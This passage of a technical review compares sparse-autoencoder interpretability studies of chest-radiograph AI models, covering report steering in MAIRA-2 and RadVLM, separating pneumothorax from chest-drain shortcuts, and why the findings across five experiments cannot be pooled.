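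GPT-4o compared each steered report with the original and gave two scores from 0 to 1, one for changes to the intended concept (on-target) and one for other changes (off-target). Any score above 0.1 counted as a change. The instructions to GPT-4o are contradictory, because they define the off-target score as how far the rest of the report stayed unchanged but also define 0 as no change. The worked example in the appendix and the published results both use a higher score for more change, so GPT-4o probably followed the second meaning.

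Steering changed other content more often than the intended concept. Averaged over all features, about 35% of reports didn't change. The "clear lungs" feature had the highest rate of changing only the intended concept, at 11.3% of reports. Steering with the effusion feature changed both effusion and other content in 27.4% of reports. With the rib-fracture feature, more than half of the reports had off-target changes and almost none had on-target changes. The features for scoliosis and telephone calls did just as badly.

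The published examples show what these categories mean in practice:

| Feature (detection F1) | $\alpha$ | Change in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Clear lungs (0.87) | +10 | Replaced a new opacity, suspicious for pneumonia, with "The lungs are clear" |
| Effusion (0.84) | +10 | Added a small left effusion and possible atelectasis |
| Pacemaker leads (0.80) | +10 | Added a pacemaker, dropped a central venous port, and moved the tip of a stomach tube into the heart |
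| Scoliosis (0.90) | +10 | Added calcified lymph nodes and sternotomy wires, but no scoliosis |
| Pacemaker (0.85) | −10 | Kept the pacemaker and dropped calcification of the aorta |
| Atelectasis (0.88) | −10 | Removed the atelectasis, an effusion and a pigtail catheter |

The first edit received a perfect score because it changed only the intended concept, yet it removed a possible pneumonia from the report. The scores measure control over the text, so an edit can score well and still make the report wrong. The extra atelectasis in the second example is easier to explain, because atelectasis often accompanies an effusion. Bouzid and colleagues judge that most off-target changes don't have this kind of explanation. Some occur because the original report was vague. If MAIRA-2 first wrote only "No significant interval change" and the steered report is a full description, almost everything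 in it counts as off-target.

How often a finding occurs limits the on-target rate. An effusion can't be removed from a report that doesn't mention one, or added to a report that already describes one on each side. Based on MIMIC-CXR's label counts, adding an effusion could succeed in roughly 77% of studies and removing one in 23%. For fractures, the limits are about 98% and 2%. A low success rate for removing fractures would therefore mean little, but the failure to add them is informative because nearly every report lacked one.

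In MAIRA-2, features that were easy to steer in one direction were usually easy to steer in the other (a rank correlation of 0.90 across 67 features). Bouzid and colleagues suggest that the features act roughly linearly, even far below the range in which they normally activate. But part of this correlation may reflect how often findings occur. A rare finding is seldom there to remove, and they also found that features active on fewer tokens were less steerable (a rank correlation of 0.40 across 50 features). They propose that MAIRA-2 represents frequent concepts better because it had more examples of them.

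The detection score, in contrast, was not strongly associated with steering success. One possible explanation is that many of these features respond to text that MAIRA-2 has already processed. A feature may reliably activate just after a mention of a rib fracture without having helped produce that mention. The researchers removed a few features of this sort beforehand, such as one for an empty comparison field, but such features can't always be recognized from their names. Alternatively, the feature directions may mix several concepts, MAIRA-2 may not represent the concepts linearly, or a fixed steering strength may be wrong for some features. Adding a random direction of the same length would show how many of the off-target changes come from the disturbance itself.

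### Steering by effect: RadVLM

In May 2026, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues avoided the problem of misleading names by choosing features by their effect on errors. Their main model was RadVLM, an 8-billion-parameter model that also describes chest radiographs. They trained SAEs with 32,768 features on vectors recorded while RadVLM generated its own reports, rather than on vectors from radiologists' reports. The training set had only 3,000 studies, selected to include rare findings. In the four layers they steered, 77% to 85% of the features were dead.

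At each of these layers, the researchers set the features on the suppression list to zero and doubled those on the boosting list. They then added a fifth of the resulting change to RadVLM's vectors. On 3,314 test reports from MIMIC-CXR, this raised the GREEN score from 27.7 to 28.8. The number of clinically significant errors also rose:

| Error type | Unsteered | Steered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
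| Missing finding | 7,888 | 7,234 | −654 |
| False finding | 5,305 | 6,417 | +1,112 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 | 1,208 | +168 |
| Wrong severity | 881 | 953 | +72 |
| False or missing comparison | 265 | 202 | −63 |
| Total | 15,379 | 16,014 | +635 |

The score can rise along with the errors because of how GREEN counts them. For a report with $M$ findings that match the radiologist's and $E$ errors,

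$$\mathrm{GREEN}=\frac{M}{M+E}$$

Recovering a missing finding adds one to $M$ and takes one from $E$, so the denominator stays the same. A false finding only adds one to the denominator. Take a report with three matches and six errors, for a score of 33%. If steering recovers one missing finding and adds two false ones, the report has four matches and seven errors, and its score rises to 36%. Three false findings would cancel the gain. In general, the number of false findings that cancels one recovered finding is one divided by the score, or about 3.6 at RadVLM's starting score. The steered reports contained about 2.1 new errors of the three main kinds for each missing finding recovered, so the GREEN score rose.

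Nooralahzadeh and colleagues argue that the extra false findings mostly reflect more complete reports with some repeated stock phrases, rather than dangerous inventions. They note that other metrics also improved, including the F1 for the 14 CheXpert labels, which rose from 47.7 to 50.3. Their argument is reasonable for the average report, but GREEN had classified these errors as clinically significant, and a false effusion can lead to an unnecessary procedure.

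To see what each feature responds to, the researchers looked at the text where it was most active in 10,000 unsteered reports. The last column of the table below shows how switching off each feature changed the number of errors per report.

| Feature | Role | Text at its strongest activations | Studies where active, of 9,951 | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | Boost | Old rib fractures, a nerve stimulator | 9,951 | +0.37 missing findings |
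| 5872 | Boost | Clear lungs and a normal heart outline | 9,951 | +0.28 false findings |
| 31611 | Suppress | Tips of catheters and pacemaker leads | 2,853 | −0.16 false findings |
| 2541 | Suppress | Effusion with atelectasis, congestion with oedema | 6,798 | −0.09 missing, +0.14 false findings |
| 4240 | Suppress | Lists such as "No pleural effusions. No pulmonary edema." | 825 | −0.09 wrong locations |

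Feature 1925 is active to some degree in every study, and the researchers interpret it as a habit of listing incidental findings, although one might name it "old rib fractures" from its strongest examples. Doubling it might make RadVLM mention more old fractures, or more findings of every kind. Feature 31611 fits their view that RadVLM sometimes uses stock phrases about devices that the image doesn't support. SAEs recover devices more reliably than other findings, but here a feature for confident device language contributes to errors.

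These effects are uncertain because the researchers screened each feature on only 100 reports. A change of −0.09 is nine errors, and picking the largest effects from 500 candidates favours those that are large by chance. At layer 24, 494 of the 500 candidates increased false findings when switched off individually. An effect this common probably comes from something the edits share, such as the disturbance to the model from switching off any feature, rather than from what each feature represents.

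Applied without retraining, the same edits worked better on IU-Xray, a collection of radiographs from Indiana University. GREEN rose from 49.7 to 53.6, missing findings fell by 850, and false findings rose by 223. In one patient, steering recovered a dialysis catheter that RadVLM had left out. In another, RadVLM had correctly described a catheter and an otherwise normal chest, but steering added an effusion and atelectasis that weren't there.

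Finding the features took about 27 GPU-hours, compared with about 350 for improving RadVLM by reinforcement learning, and steering adds less than 5% to the time needed to write a report. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues count errors by type, not by finding, so it is unclear whether the 654 recovered findings are mostly devices and effusions or include fractures and nodules.

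## Separating pneumothorax from chest drains

SAEs recover devices more readily than disease, and the two are easy to confuse in pneumothorax. A large pneumothorax is usually treated with a chest drain, a tube that passes between the ribs and lets the air out. The tube is much easier to see on a radiograph than the thin line at the lung's edge, so a classifier trained on hospital images can score well by detecting the tube. It will then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. An SAE feature that seems to represent pneumothorax could likewise represent the tube, and MedSAE's only description of a pneumothorax also mentions lines and tubes.

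### How much do classifiers depend on the drain?

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) compared pneumothorax detection with and without chest drains in ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 radiographs from the US National Institutes of Health. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a DenseNet-121, a widely used image classifier, noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain, and then labelled the test images for drains. The classifier's AUROC was 0.94 for pneumothorax with a drain and 0.77 without, against 0.87 overall. Since 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients who were already being treated.

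Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, found a smaller gap in the same direction, with an AUROC of 0.85 on images with drains and 0.77 on those without. However, *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) describes a model, tested on images whose labels radiologists had checked, that performed about as well on images without chest tubes.

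More recently, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested MedCLIP, the model whose embeddings MedSAE decomposes. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, they froze MedCLIP's image encoder, attached 17 linear probes at successive depths and trained the probes on 69,625 NIH images. The last probe had an AUROC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a gap of 0.028 rather than 0.17.

This smaller gap doesn't show that the probe ignores drains. The subgroup table suggests that each AUROC compares patients with the same drain status. If so, the drain can't help the classifier within either subgroup. Suppose a classifier gave every patient with a drain a score of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. Its AUROC would be 0.5 in both subgroups, with no gap, even though it relied entirely on the drain. Exposing the shortcut requires comparing patients who have a pneumothorax but no drain with patients who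 have a drain but no pneumothorax. This classifier would rank every such pair in the wrong order.

Pedersen and colleagues also measured the probe's confidence, meaning how far its predicted probability is from 0.5. Confidence stayed low for all groups through the first 13 blocks of the encoder, then rose most for patients with a pneumothorax. Among patients without one, it was higher for those with a drain. The researchers read this late rise as a sign of a localised shortcut, because earlier experiments with artificial coloured squares showed a similar pattern. But a pneumothorax is localised too, so a probe that detected the disease might also become confident late. The measure also ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether a drain made the probe more confident that a pneumothorax was present or that it was absent.

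The drain labels are also a problem. People annotated drains only on images with a pneumothorax, and a classifier labelled all the others. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found a drain in three that were labelled as having none. Of the 22,931 test images without pneumothorax, 10,494 (46%) are labelled as having a drain, which seems high. Random labelling errors mix the two subgroups and would tend to shrink any real difference between them.

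### A training set in which every pneumothorax has a drain

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) created an extreme version of the problem and used an SAE to correct it. Their training set has 1,152 CheXpert radiographs, one per patient. Half show both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half show neither, so a classifier can fit the labels equally well by detecting either one. The drain labels are detector outputs from a dataset published by Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues.

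The classifier is a linear readout of the averaged output embeddings from a frozen RAD-DINO encoder. The test set has four groups of 25 patients, one for each combination of pneumothorax and drain status. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% when the same readout was trained on data balanced across the groups.

The researchers then trained a TopK SAE on RAD-DINO's patch embeddings, which may also suit small findings better than the class token does. The SAE has 12,288 features, with 64 active at a time. They kept the 120 features whose peak activation on an image best separated pneumothorax from non-pneumothorax in the training set. Every pneumothorax case in that set has a drain, so this selection picks up features for pneumothorax, for drains, and for anything else that differs between the two groups of patients.

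An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, next judged each of the 120 features from a montage of the five training radiographs that activate it most, with the most active patches highlighted. The agent was given no drain labels or activation statistics. Using images improves on the feature names for SAE-Rad and MAIRA-2, which came from text alone. The researchers ran the agent with two prompts.

| | Tube prompt | General prompt |
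|---|---|---|
| What it reveals | Every pneumothorax in the training data has a drain | Nothing about drains |
| What the agent scores | Whether the feature marks a tube, drain, catheter or line | Whether it marks something other than evidence of pneumothorax |
| Features scoring at least 8 out of 10 | 24 | 38 |

With the general prompt, the agent judged 38 of the 120 features (32%) to be clearly spurious. These mark drains, ECG electrodes, text printed on the image, or the image's border. Only 18 features scored at least 8 under both prompts. The other six that the agent called tubes scored below 8 under the general prompt, even though it lists medical devices as spurious. The scores evidently depend on the prompt's wording, and the researchers don't report a check by a radiologist.

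### From spurious features to a corrected classifier

Fel and colleagues used the selected features only to sort images. They took 600 more training radiographs, 150 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain (present or absent), and scored each one by how strongly it activated the spurious features. Among the 300 images with a pneumothorax, they paired the highest-scoring 40% with the lowest-scoring 40%, then did the same for the 300 without, giving 240 pairs in total. Both images in a pair have the same pneumothorax label, so the average difference between their embeddings should point along the drain and other spurious cues rather than the disease.

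Call this direction $\mathbf{v}$ and the readout's weights $\mathbf{w}$. In its simplest form, the new training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{R}+\lambda\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{v})^2$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the ordinary classification loss. The penalty is zero only when moving an embedding along $\mathbf{v}$ leaves the classifier's score unchanged. Fel and colleagues tried several other penalties, and prove that for a linear readout they all vanish under this same condition.

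As a toy example, suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first for the drain and the second for the pneumothorax. Each training patient's embedding is either (2, 0.5) or (0, 0). Ordinary training tends to produce weights along the line joining these points, such as (2, 0.5). The penalty forces the first weight to zero, which might give weights of (0, 4).

| Patient | Embedding | Score with weights (2, 0.5) | Score with weights (0, 4) |
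|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax and drain | (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | 2 |
| Pneumothorax only | (0, 0.5) | 0.25 | 2 |
| Drain only | (2, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

With the threshold halfway between the two kinds of training patient, the first classifier misses the untreated pneumothorax and wrongly reports one in the patient who has only a drain. The second classifies all four patients correctly. But the penalty works only because the embedding already contains usable information about the pneumothorax outside the penalised direction.

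Real drains enter from either side and follow different courses, so one direction may not cover them all. Fel and colleagues therefore also penalised sets of several directions, adding the main directions in which the 240 pair differences varied. Sets of eight worked better than a single direction. Projecting the direction computed from drain labels onto the space spanned by these eight kept about 98% of its length, so the agent's choice of features had produced a set that nearly contained the label-based direction.

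### What the accuracy figures support

The penalties closed most of the gap between 33.3% and 56.0% when they used the direction computed from drain labels. Some versions that used several directions based on the agent's features matched or exceeded 56.0%, under both the tube prompt and the general one.

Fel and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for patients with pneumothorax and no drain, the group of most clinical interest. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups, so accuracy for these patients was at least 33.3% with ordinary training and at least 56.0% in the best corrected versions. Patients with a drain and no pneumothorax may have been the worst group in some runs.

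The paper describes the result of balanced training, 56% accuracy in the worst of four groups of 25, as a ceiling. Random guessing between the two answers would average only about 40% in the worst group, but the readout is still far from reliable even without the shortcut. Errors in the drain and pneumothorax labels may account for some of this. Averaging over patches may also contribute, since a thin line that crosses 20 of 1,369 patches makes up less than 2% of the average.

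In a group of 25, one patient changes accuracy by four percentage points, and the standard error is about ten points. The claim that the method exceeds balanced training is therefore weakly supported. The rise from 33% to 56% is better supported, though it too amounts to only about six patients in a group.

The researchers compared their method with ordinary and balanced training, with established methods for erasing a concept from the embedding, and with the direction from drain labels. The erasure methods also came close to balanced training. The researchers don't report a run using features picked at random from the 120, or all 120 together. If either had worked as well, the agent's judgement would have contributed little.

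The method also depends on drain labels more than its description suggests. Fel and colleagues computed the directions from the agent's features without drain labels, but used the labels to balance the 600 images and to tune the penalty and the number of directions on 100 validation patients. The balancing matters because if every pneumothorax among the 600 had a drain, ranking those images could only separate conspicuous drains from faint ones. Anyone who has 600 images with both labels could also train the readout on them directly. A more convincing test would draw the 600 at random from a hospital's records, where some pneumothoraces have no drain but nobody has marked which.

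### Did any feature isolate the pneumothorax?

Fel and colleagues don't report a feature for pneumothorax itself. The features they present mark drains, electrodes, printed text and image borders. Both prompts had a category for genuine evidence of pneumothorax, such as the lung's edge or an area with no lung markings, but the paper doesn't report how many of the 120 features the agent placed there. The researchers didn't need such a feature, because the readout learned pneumothorax from the labels and the whole averaged embedding. The experiment shows that the SAE isolated devices well enough to identify images that contain them. It also suggests that RAD-DINO encodes some evidence of pneumothorax apart from the drain, but it doesn't show that the SAE isolated that evidence.

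The 600 balanced radiographs would allow a direct test, because features for the drain, the disease and the combination should behave differently in the four groups:

| Feature responds to | Both present | Pneumothorax only | Drain only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | Active | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| Pneumothorax | Active | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Only the combination | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

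Montages alone are a poor way to tell whether a feature responds to pneumothorax or to a chest drain. Every pneumothorax in the training set used for the montages has a drain, and a drain may run close to the edge of the collapsed lung, so a single highlighted patch could contain both.

A similar case with text suggests that a simpler method might do as well as the SAE. SHIFT removes a text classifier's sensitivity to an unintended cue by switching off SAE features that people judge irrelevant to the task. A standard test uses short biographies, where the classifier should predict a person's profession without relying on gender. An Alignment Forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, reports that deleting gender-related words from the biased training data gave 92.7% accuracy on unbiased data, while a classifier trained on unbiased data reached 89%. The equivalent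 for radiographs would be to paint over the drains before computing the embeddings. Leaving out the patches that contain a drain after that step might not be enough, because attention has already spread information about the drain to other patches.

Even if an SAE finds only devices, it can help with auditing by revealing cues that nobody thought to label. The general prompt never mentioned drains, yet it led to features for drains, electrodes and printed text. An auditor could use such a list to decide which subgroups to test, for example by collecting pneumothoraces on which no tube feature is active and measuring the classifier's accuracy there. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had some success with a simpler method. They grouped pneumothorax images by the classifier's internal vectors and found that 17% of the images in a cluster with many errors had a drain, compared with 84% in a cluster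 with few errors. With this method, someone still has to work out what the images in a cluster share. SAE features highlight a particular place on the image, which makes the cue easier to recognise.

However, Fel and colleagues selected the 120 features for their association with the label, and a classifier may ignore a feature even if it is associated with the label.

### Prevalence calibration

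A known shortcut can be corrected without an SAE. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, treat this as a calibration problem. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the patients it gives a 70% probability of disease have the disease. Ordinary training tends to calibrate a classifier separately for patients with and without drains, based on each group's rate of pneumothorax in the training data.

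In their training sets, 75% of patients with a pneumothorax have a drain, and 75% of those without one don't. With equal numbers of each, the rate of pneumothorax is 75% among patients with a drain and 25% among the rest. To convert a predicted probability $r$ from a group's own rate $\pi_g$ to a common rate $\pi^*$, one can use

$$\frac{r'}{1-r'}=\frac{r}{1-r}\times\frac{\pi^*/(1-\pi^*)}{\pi_g/(1-\pi_g)}$$

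which is their formula written in terms of odds. With a common rate of 50%, this divides the odds by three for patients with a drain and multiplies them by three for the others. Suppose a patient with a drain and no pneumothorax gets 0.60, while a patient with an untreated pneumothorax gets 0.50. After the correction they have 0.33 and 0.75, so the untreated patient now ranks higher.

In practice, Kina and Petersen fit a separate calibration curve for each group instead of applying the formula directly. They fit the curves on validation images that are weighted to cancel the difference in rates. They also propose a version for use during training. It penalises differences in average score between patients with and without drains, calculated separately for those with and without a pneumothorax.

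They measured two AUROCs. The aligned score compares patients who have both a pneumothorax and a drain with patients who have neither, so the shortcut helps. The misaligned score compares pneumothorax without a drain with a drain without pneumothorax, so the shortcut hurts. Recalibrating ordinary classifiers gave these results:

| Image encoder and dataset | Aligned, before and after | Misaligned, before and after |
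|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CheXpert | 0.995, 0.73 | 0.23, 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP (frozen), CheXpert | 0.89, 0.76 | 0.57, 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight (frozen), CheXpert | 0.90, 0.73 | 0.64, 0.89 |
| DenseNet-121, SIIM-ACR | 0.99, 0.89 | 0.50, 0.73 |

The first row is the most informative. Before recalibration, DenseNet ranked the patient with only a drain above the patient with an untreated pneumothorax in 77% of such pairs. A calibration curve normally keeps the order of patients within each group, so it can't add information about the disease. If DenseNet had learned only to detect the drain, both scores would have ended near 0.5. Kina and Petersen conclude that evidence of the disease remains in the representation and that the final classification step is the main problem.

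The correction overshot for the two frozen encoders. Their misaligned scores ended well above their aligned ones, so the recalibrated classifiers tend to give higher pneumothorax scores to patients without drains. The test sets are also small. If the 100 test images divide evenly into four groups, each AUROC compares 25 patients with 25 others and has a standard error of about 0.07 at a score of 0.73. The rise from 0.23 to 0.73 is far larger than that error, but many of the smaller differences between methods are not.

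These scores aren't comparable with the accuracies from the SAE experiment, which used a different encoder and a perfect link between drain and disease. Recalibration can't work with a perfect link, because if every patient with a drain has a pneumothorax, the odds in the formula become infinite. It also requires knowing in advance that the drain is the shortcut.

The correction also needs the drain status of every new patient. A detector could supply this. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) reports one with 100% sensitivity and 97.1% accuracy on held-out images from NEATX, a set of drain annotations for the NIH collection. But according to Pedersen and colleagues, NEATX covers only images with a pneumothorax, so those figures are weak evidence of how the detector would perform on other patients. Detector errors could seriously distort the score. For a patient with an untreated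 pneumothorax and a score of 0.50, the correction should raise the score to 0.75, but it would lower it to 0.25 if the detector mistook a feeding tube for a drain.

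## Findings compared across the studies

Pleural effusion has the best support of any single disease in the five papers. SAE-Rad has a feature whose strongest images show effusion, a MedSAE description of effusion passed a test on new images, and steering can add effusion to MAIRA-2's reports. None of the papers reports a feature for a lung nodule or mass. Most other findings have intermediate support. Several look better recovered than they are because their only features come from text.

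### One table for five experiments

The table below marks each finding as encoded, isolated, named or causal, the four senses of "recovered" defined earlier, and a cell can have more than one mark. The other rules are:

- *Isolated* requires only that the study presents a feature whose strongest images show the finding.
- *Named* uses a cutoff from the study itself (70% accuracy for MedSAE, an F1 of 0.75 for MAIRA-2). "From text" means that the judge never received the image.
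- *Causal* requires at least one published example. "Mixed" means that other content often changed too.
- *Not reported*: the study could have found such a feature but presents none.
- *Not tested*: the study did not look for one.

"In combination" means that every description of the finding also mentions something else.

| Finding | SAE-Rad | MedSAE | CXR-LanIC | MAIRA-2 | Drain experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
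| Tubes, lines, pacemakers | Isolated, causal | Named in combination | Not reported | Named from text, causal (mixed) | Isolated |
| Pleural effusion | Isolated | Named | Not reported | Named from text, causal (mixed) | Not tested |
| Enlarged heart | Isolated, causal | Named in combination | Not reported | Named from text, causal (mixed) | Not tested |
| Oedema | Not reported | Named | Not reported | Named from text | Not tested |
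| Opacity of unstated cause | Isolated | Named | Not reported | Named from text, in combination | Not tested |
| Consolidation | Not reported | Named | Not reported | Not reported | Not tested |
| Scoliosis | Isolated | Not reported | Not reported | Named from text | Not tested |
| Pneumothorax | Not reported | Named in combination | Not reported | Named from text, in combination | Encoded |
| Interstitial lung disease | Not reported | Named in combination | Not reported | Not reported | Not tested |
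| Atelectasis | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Named from text, causal (mixed) | Not tested |
| Emphysema | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Named from text | Not tested |
| Rib fracture | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Named from text | Not tested |
| Pleural thickening | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Named from text | Not tested |
| Nodule or mass | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not tested |

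The rule for *isolated* is lenient, because the images that activate a feature most strongly don't show how closely it tracks the finding across all the others. Renzulli and colleagues correlated every MedSAE feature with every label, but they summarised the results as an average entropy. The evidence for the drain features is somewhat better, because Fel and colleagues used them to build a set of directions that nearly contained the direction computed from drain labels. The drain cell isn't marked causal, because they retrained the classifier to ignore those directions and did not change any feature's activation.

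The CXR-LanIC column has the same entry throughout because *CXR-LanIC* gives neither names for its patterns nor an accuracy for each finding.

### Devices, effusion, an enlarged heart and oedema

More features describe devices than any other finding, and those in SAE-Rad range from pacemakers to piercings. Yet MedSAE, the only one of the five studies to test feature names against new images, has no description that mentions only a device, while three mention only effusion.

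MedSAE's feature labels include an enlarged heart only in combination with other findings. Similarly, Bouzid and colleagues found a MAIRA-2 feature that covers congestion, an enlarged heart and effusion together (F1 0.78). Steering against this feature removed all three findings from a report and left the rest almost unchanged. The feature may represent heart failure as a syndrome, since MAIRA-2 also has separate features for an enlarged heart and for effusion.

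Oedema only just belongs in this group, because MedSAE is the only image-based study that names it. It does appear in seven of MedSAE's 21 descriptions. SAE-Rad's feature for opacities in both lungs might respond to oedema, but might equally respond to pneumonia.

### Findings recovered in part or in combination

One of MedSAE's 21 descriptions covers only consolidation, and its 77% accuracy is the second highest. In MAIRA-2's shortlist, consolidation appears only in the names of features for clear lungs, where it is listed as absent. Scoliosis has one image-based feature, the curved spine in SAE-Rad. MAIRA-2's scoliosis feature comes from text, and steering with it failed.

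Much of the evidence on pneumothorax involves chest tubes. MedSAE's only description of pneumothorax mentions tubes. Excluding names for clear lungs, two feature names in MAIRA-2's shortlist mention pneumothorax. One feature tracks changes after a chest tube is removed (F1 0.86), and the other covers changes over time in either pneumothorax or air around the heart (F1 0.76). The "encoded" mark for the drain experiment comes from a readout of the whole averaged embedding, not from a feature.

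Interstitial lung disease, which thickens the tissue between the air spaces, also appears once in MedSAE, as "diffuse" disease in both lungs together with central lines. This is some evidence that sparse autoencoders can recover widespread interstitial disease, but not that they can recover subtle interstitial changes.

### Findings with no image-based feature

Atelectasis and emphysema would rank much higher if evidence from text counted as much as evidence from images. MAIRA-2 has features for them with F1 scores of up to 0.94 and 0.92, respectively, but no image-based study presents a feature for either. The word "emphysema" in two MedSAE descriptions refers to air under the skin, which is a different condition.

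Some of the names given to MAIRA-2's features suggest that the features track the wording of reports. The feature for pleural scarring or thickening is described as "often unchanged", which nobody can judge from a single image. A second rib-fracture feature (F1 0.86) combines healed fractures with comparison to earlier images. Either feature may still respond partly to the radiograph, but its name isn't evidence that it does. Outside the five experiments, the linear probe that Pérez-García and colleagues trained on RAD-DINO found only weak evidence of rib fractures.

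The closest example for nodules is an SAE-Rad report on a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that can scatter small nodules through the lungs. The report correctly describes nodular opacities in both upper lungs, but it also mentions the patient's "known history of sarcoidosis", so the description may have come from earlier reports. Even if it came from the image, widespread nodules are much easier to detect than a single one.

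### Detecting a finding and specifying it

A clinician needs to know where a central line's tip lies before using it, so a report should give the tip's position as well as note the catheter. In one example from Abdulaal and colleagues, SAE-Rad described a catheter tip relatively far along the right pulmonary artery, and the radiologist agreed. But the radiologist's sentence begins "As before", so an earlier report probably gave the same position. SAE-Rad may have taken the position from that report, because its prompt can include earlier ones. For another patient, SAE-Rad reported the tip in the superior vena cava "or at the cavoatrial junction", where that vein meets the heart. Central lines usually end in one of these places, so the sentence would fit most patients who have one.

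MAIRA-2 has features for a tube's exact distance from landmarks such as the carina, where the windpipe divides (F1 0.90), and for a central line at a stated position (0.92). A high score shows that the feature responds to text describing such positions, but not that the positions are correct.

Descriptions of an effusion's side, size or loculation have the same problem as the earlier example of oedema and cardiomegaly. The description "right-sided effusion" could pass MedSAE's cutoff even if the feature responds to any effusion.

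The size given for a finding can also come from somewhere other than the image. One SAE-Rad report describes a "moderate to large" right effusion. The radiologist gave no size and thought the opacity was probably a mixture of fluid and collapsed or consolidated lung, perhaps with a raised diaphragm. The clinician who compared the two reports still counted the size as correct. In MAIRA-2, steering with the effusion feature added a "small left" effusion to a report that originally described an opacity at the left base. The feature's name includes neither side nor size, so the rest of the model probably supplied both.

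For opacities, the missing detail is usually the cause. One MedSAE description attributes widespread infiltrates to "pulmonary edema or infectious process", and a MAIRA-2 feature describes an opacity behind the heart as indicating "volume loss or infection". This vagueness may be appropriate, because doctors often can't determine the cause from a radiograph alone. A fair test would need patients whose diagnosis doctors later confirmed with methods such as CT or laboratory tests.

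Comparing only patients who have a finding can test whether a feature specifies details such as the finding's side, separately from whether it detects the finding. For example, among patients with an effusion on one side, one can measure how well the feature's activation distinguishes left from right. A feature that responds to effusions on either side should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on this comparison, however well it detects effusions.

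### Why the results cannot be pooled

The five experiments differ in almost everything that determines whether a finding is marked as recovered, so the totals for each finding, such as three studies for effusion and one for rib fracture, are not directly comparable.

| Experiment | Input to the sparse network | Who described the features, and from what | Features named or shown |
|---|---|---|---|
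| SAE-Rad | Class token | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from reports | About a dozen of 49,152 |
| MedSAE | Image embedding | MedGemma, from images | 21 descriptions from about 5,700 live features |
| CXR-LanIC | Image and report embeddings | Nobody yet | 5,000 kept of 1.5 million, none named |
| MAIRA-2 | Vectors mostly for words | GPT-4o, from text | 74 of 16,384 |
| Drain experiment | Patch embeddings | Claude Opus 5.5, from images | 120 judged of 12,288, a few shown |

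The cutoffs don't convert into one another either. Suppose a judge accepts a share $r$ of the active examples and a share $f$ of the inactive ones. With equal numbers of each,

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{r+1-f}{2},\qquad F_1=\frac{2r}{1+r+f}$$

A lenient judge with $r=0.9$ and $f=0.5$ and a strict judge with $r=0.45$ and $f=0.05$ both have an accuracy of 70%, but the lenient judge has an F1 of 0.75 and the strict judge 0.60. F1 therefore favours broad descriptions. This matters for MAIRA-2, where Bouzid and colleagues found that recall was consistently higher than precision, which they take as a sign that the descriptions are not specific enough.

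The experiments also aren't independent. SAE-Rad, MAIRA-2 and the drain experiment all use versions of RAD-DINO, so a finding that RAD-DINO encodes poorly would tend to be missing from all three. The sparse networks in SAE-Rad, CXR-LanIC and MAIRA-2 were trained on the Boston images or reports, and those in the other two studies on Stanford's. Because the five studies draw on only two hospitals, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had used a different hospital.

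### What a missing feature means

A finding's absence from a short list of features is only weak evidence that the SAE didn't learn it. If 100 of the 49,152 features in SAE-Rad's dictionary were for rib fractures, a random dozen would include at least one of them only about 2% of the time. Authors also tend to choose striking examples for their figures, which favours pacemakers over faint lines.

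Absence from MedSAE's list is more informative, because the list comes from a search of the whole dictionary. But to be listed, a nodule feature would have to pass MedGemma's naming and detection steps. If five such features existed and each had a 20% chance of passing both steps, the list would omit all five about a third of the time.

More than 200 of the 288 MAIRA-2 features with an F1 above 0.75 are missing from the shortlist of 74. Bouzid and colleagues released descriptions of all the features they interpreted, so anyone can search them for "nodule" and "mass" in minutes. A match would show that MAIRA-2 represents the word or the concept, but not that it detects nodules on the image.

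### The missing test

A direct comparison would measure three things for each label on the same held-out images: how well a linear probe on the embedding detects the finding, how well the best single feature does, and how well the best ten features do together. None of the five experiments reports this comparison. The possible results would separate explanations that the feature lists can't:

| Linear probe | Best ten features | Best single feature | Likely explanation |
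|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | One feature isolates the finding |
| High | High | Low | The SAE splits the finding among several features |
| High | Low | Low | The embedding contains the finding, but the SAE spreads it thinly or loses it |
| Low | Low | Low | The embedding has little usable information, or the labels are poor |

The test should be run with ten features as well as with one because an SAE may split a finding into narrower versions. Suppose it has three effusion features, each active on a different third of the effusion images and on nothing else. Each has an AUROC of only 0.67, but together they detect every effusion. A second probe, trained on the SAE's reconstruction, would help interpret the third row of the table. If it does as well as the first probe, the SAE has kept the information and spread it over many features, but if it does much worse, the SAE has lost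 the information.

Studies need to choose features on different images from those used for the final score, or rare findings will seem better recovered than they are. Suppose an SAE has 50,000 features, each active on a random 5% of images, and only 25 images show a nodule. The best-matching feature would, by chance, be active on seven or eight of those 25, about six times the expected rate.

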